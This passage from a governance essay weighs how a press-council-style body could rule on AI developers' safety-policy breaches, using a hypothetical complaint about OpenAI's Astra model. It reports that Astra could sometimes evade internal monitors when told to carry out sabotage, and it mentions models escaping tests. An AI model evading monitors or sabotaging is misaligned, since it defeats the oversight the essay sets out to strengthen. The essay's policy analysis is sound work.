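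Without a settlement, the panel would have asked whether and when OpenAI had estimated the risk of losing control of Astra, and which tier it had chosen. IPSO cannot compel an answer in an ordinary inquiry. OpenAI could have replied that its assessment was confidential, much as the Telegraph did over its article on school fees. An AI panel could follow IPSO's ruling in that case and treat a refusal to answer as a failure to show care. That would encourage developers to answer, but it would not reveal which tier Astra had reached.

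In OpenAI's framework, tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests, including detection by people or programs that monitor its written reasoning. According to the system card, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, and it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The panel would need technical advice on whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably".

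The panel could rule on the complaint without settling that question. For loss of control, it could decide whether OpenAI had made an assessment and published enough details of it. If OpenAI produced a dated assessment, the panel might find only that the published summary was not detailed enough. If OpenAI produced nothing, the panel could find that it had broken its promise to estimate this risk, unless it explained why an estimate had not been practicable. For cyber offence, the published Critical rating would probably be enough. The complaint about harmful manipulation would fail because the policy has no tiers for it. The panel therefore seems most likely to uphold the complaint in part.

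At the pace of the "one in 12" case, the panel would not have finished until around 25 January 2027. OpenAI released three of the relevant models or previews between June and September 2026, so the ruling might well have concerned a model that customers had already replaced.

The panel could correct the documents by ordering OpenAI to add the missing assessment to the card and to link the ruling from the page where customers choose a model, but it could not make Astra safer. If the assessment showed that the model needed stronger safeguards, an IPSO-style council could not stop its release or take it off the market. It could only publish the finding and pass it to the attorney general.

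### What would a ruling have to cost?

A developer has a financial reason to avoid a breach when p × (R + C + L) is greater than G, where p is the chance of being caught, R the cost of damage to its reputation, C the cost of putting things right, L the legal cost and G the gain from the breach. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer subject to the Act's main duties. For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes' worth.

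Suppose this company expects a new model to increase its revenue by 5%, or $1 billion a year. By skipping a two-week test, it can collect about $38 million sooner. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, and a single $1 million penalty is the only legal cost, deterrence requires:

0.5 × (R + C + $1 million) > $38 million

R + C > $75 million

C would be small if the company only had to run the test late and amend a document, so nearly all of the $75 million would have to come from reputational damage. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the figure would be $379 million. Both figures are calculated from the extra revenue alone. Subtracting the cost of running the model would lower them, while an advantage over competitors that lasted beyond the two weeks would raise them.

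Those sums are much larger than the penalty, but they are a tiny fraction of a leading developer's value. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in June 2026. A fall of less than 0.01% would cost its shareholders $75 million, so a ruling that made investors slightly more cautious could cause a loss that large. But investors might conclude that a company willing to skip a slow test would beat its competitors, in which case the ruling would not lower its valuation.

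Customers may be a more reliable source of pressure. A bank or a hospital could require its supplier to report every adverse ruling, and a government could refuse to buy from a company that ignored rulings against it, although few individuals choose a chatbot by reading rulings. There is no evidence yet that these customers would do so. The press's experience is also discouraging, since repeated rulings did not stop the Express from publishing misleading headlines.

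A council might do more good by raising p, the chance of detection. In this example, raising it from 10% to 50% reduces the reputational cost needed to deter the breach by about $300 million. Regular checks could achieve that for missing reports, but detecting a skipped test would still require records or an informant. Heavy legal penalties are another option. If the same breach also broke the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for this company. Even a 10% chance of paying it would outweigh the $38 million gain, if the company expected the Commission to impose it.

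### What if the harm is too severe to correct?

A newspaper can correct wrong figures after publishing them, but a correction would be useless after an attack with a biological weapon. No complaints procedure can solve this problem, and a voluntary council would be a poor substitute for a regulator that could stop the release of a dangerous model.

Most breaches of a safety policy are failures to prepare, and they happen before anybody gets hurt. A council that found a missing assessment in time could help prevent harm, but IPSO's usual pace would be far too slow. The council would need an urgent procedure for cases where the promise is clear and the facts are simple, perhaps with a provisional ruling within ten days. Press Gazette reported that The New World, a British magazine, had suggested something similar for the press, with IPSO issuing "an emergency interim finding" on the Southbank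 Centre coverage. Provisional rulings can be wrong, so the developer should be able to reply first and ask for a full hearing afterwards.

### What if there is no victim to complain?

Letting anyone complain to an AI council would help. Koene recommends that press councils that accept complaints only from people with a personal stake consider accepting them from others too. But campaign groups choose cases that interest them and lack access to internal information, so an AI council should also open its own inquiries, as many press councils can.

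AI developers are easier to monitor than newspapers in one respect. No council can check the thousands of articles a newspaper publishes each year, but a dozen AI developers release so few major models that a small staff could examine every system card. The council could also keep a calendar of promised reports and write to the developer as soon as one was late.

A council for AI safety policies should be required to open an inquiry in certain circumstances, such as after a major escape from a test or a credible report from an employee. The Press Recognition Panel complains that the present system of British press regulation "leaves its strongest powers unused", and a council with complete discretion over when to open inquiries could easily do the same.

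### What if the developer rewrites its policy?

No newspaper in IPSO can change the rules alone. Even a recent amendment to the complaints procedure needed approval from IPSO's board, the publishers and the company that funds it, according to InPublishing. An AI developer can change its safety policy without anyone else's approval, and might do so just before a release that would otherwise break it.

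The council could judge each company by the policy in force when the conduct took place, so a later change would not excuse an earlier breach. Member companies could also agree to publish any weakening of their policies 30 days before it took effect. Urgent changes, such as replacing a test that had turned out to be useless, would need an exception, but the company would have to give the council its reasons.

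A notice period would only have delayed Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. Yoshino and Lemos would go further by using outside standards that a company cannot change for its own convenience. They suggest international human rights law as one option, but it offers little help in deciding whether a particular test for sabotage is good enough.

### What if only a few companies join?

If three developers funded the council equally, any one of them could cut its budget by a third by leaving. The adjudicators would also deal with the same few companies repeatedly, and might become reluctant to offend them.

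Meta's Oversight Board oversees only Meta but still rules against it, partly because Meta put the board's funding into an irrevocable trust. Founding developers could do the same, with enough money to cover at least five years. The contract should require a year's notice from a departing company and keep it answerable for breaches it committed as a member. The council would also need a reserve for legal costs. In *Jonathan Coulter v Independent Press Standards Organisation CIC*, a complainant challenged decisions of IPSO's committee in court, and a large AI developer could afford a much longer case.

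These arrangements would make leaving harder, but they don't give a developer a reason to join. Letting courts or regulators consider the council's findings could provide one, though it would also add a risk. A ruling in OpenAI's favour would help it show that it had acted reasonably and in good faith, which matters under SB 53, while a ruling against it would give California's attorney general a reasoned analysis to start from. A judge should remain free to disagree with either ruling.

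If courts could use the council's findings, company lawyers would tell staff to admit nothing to the council. Irish defamation law deals with a similar problem by preventing courts from treating an apology as an admission of liability. An AI law could protect corrections in the same way, while still allowing courts to read the council's final ruling. It should not protect the underlying documents, because a developer could then hide evidence from the attorney general by giving it to the council first.
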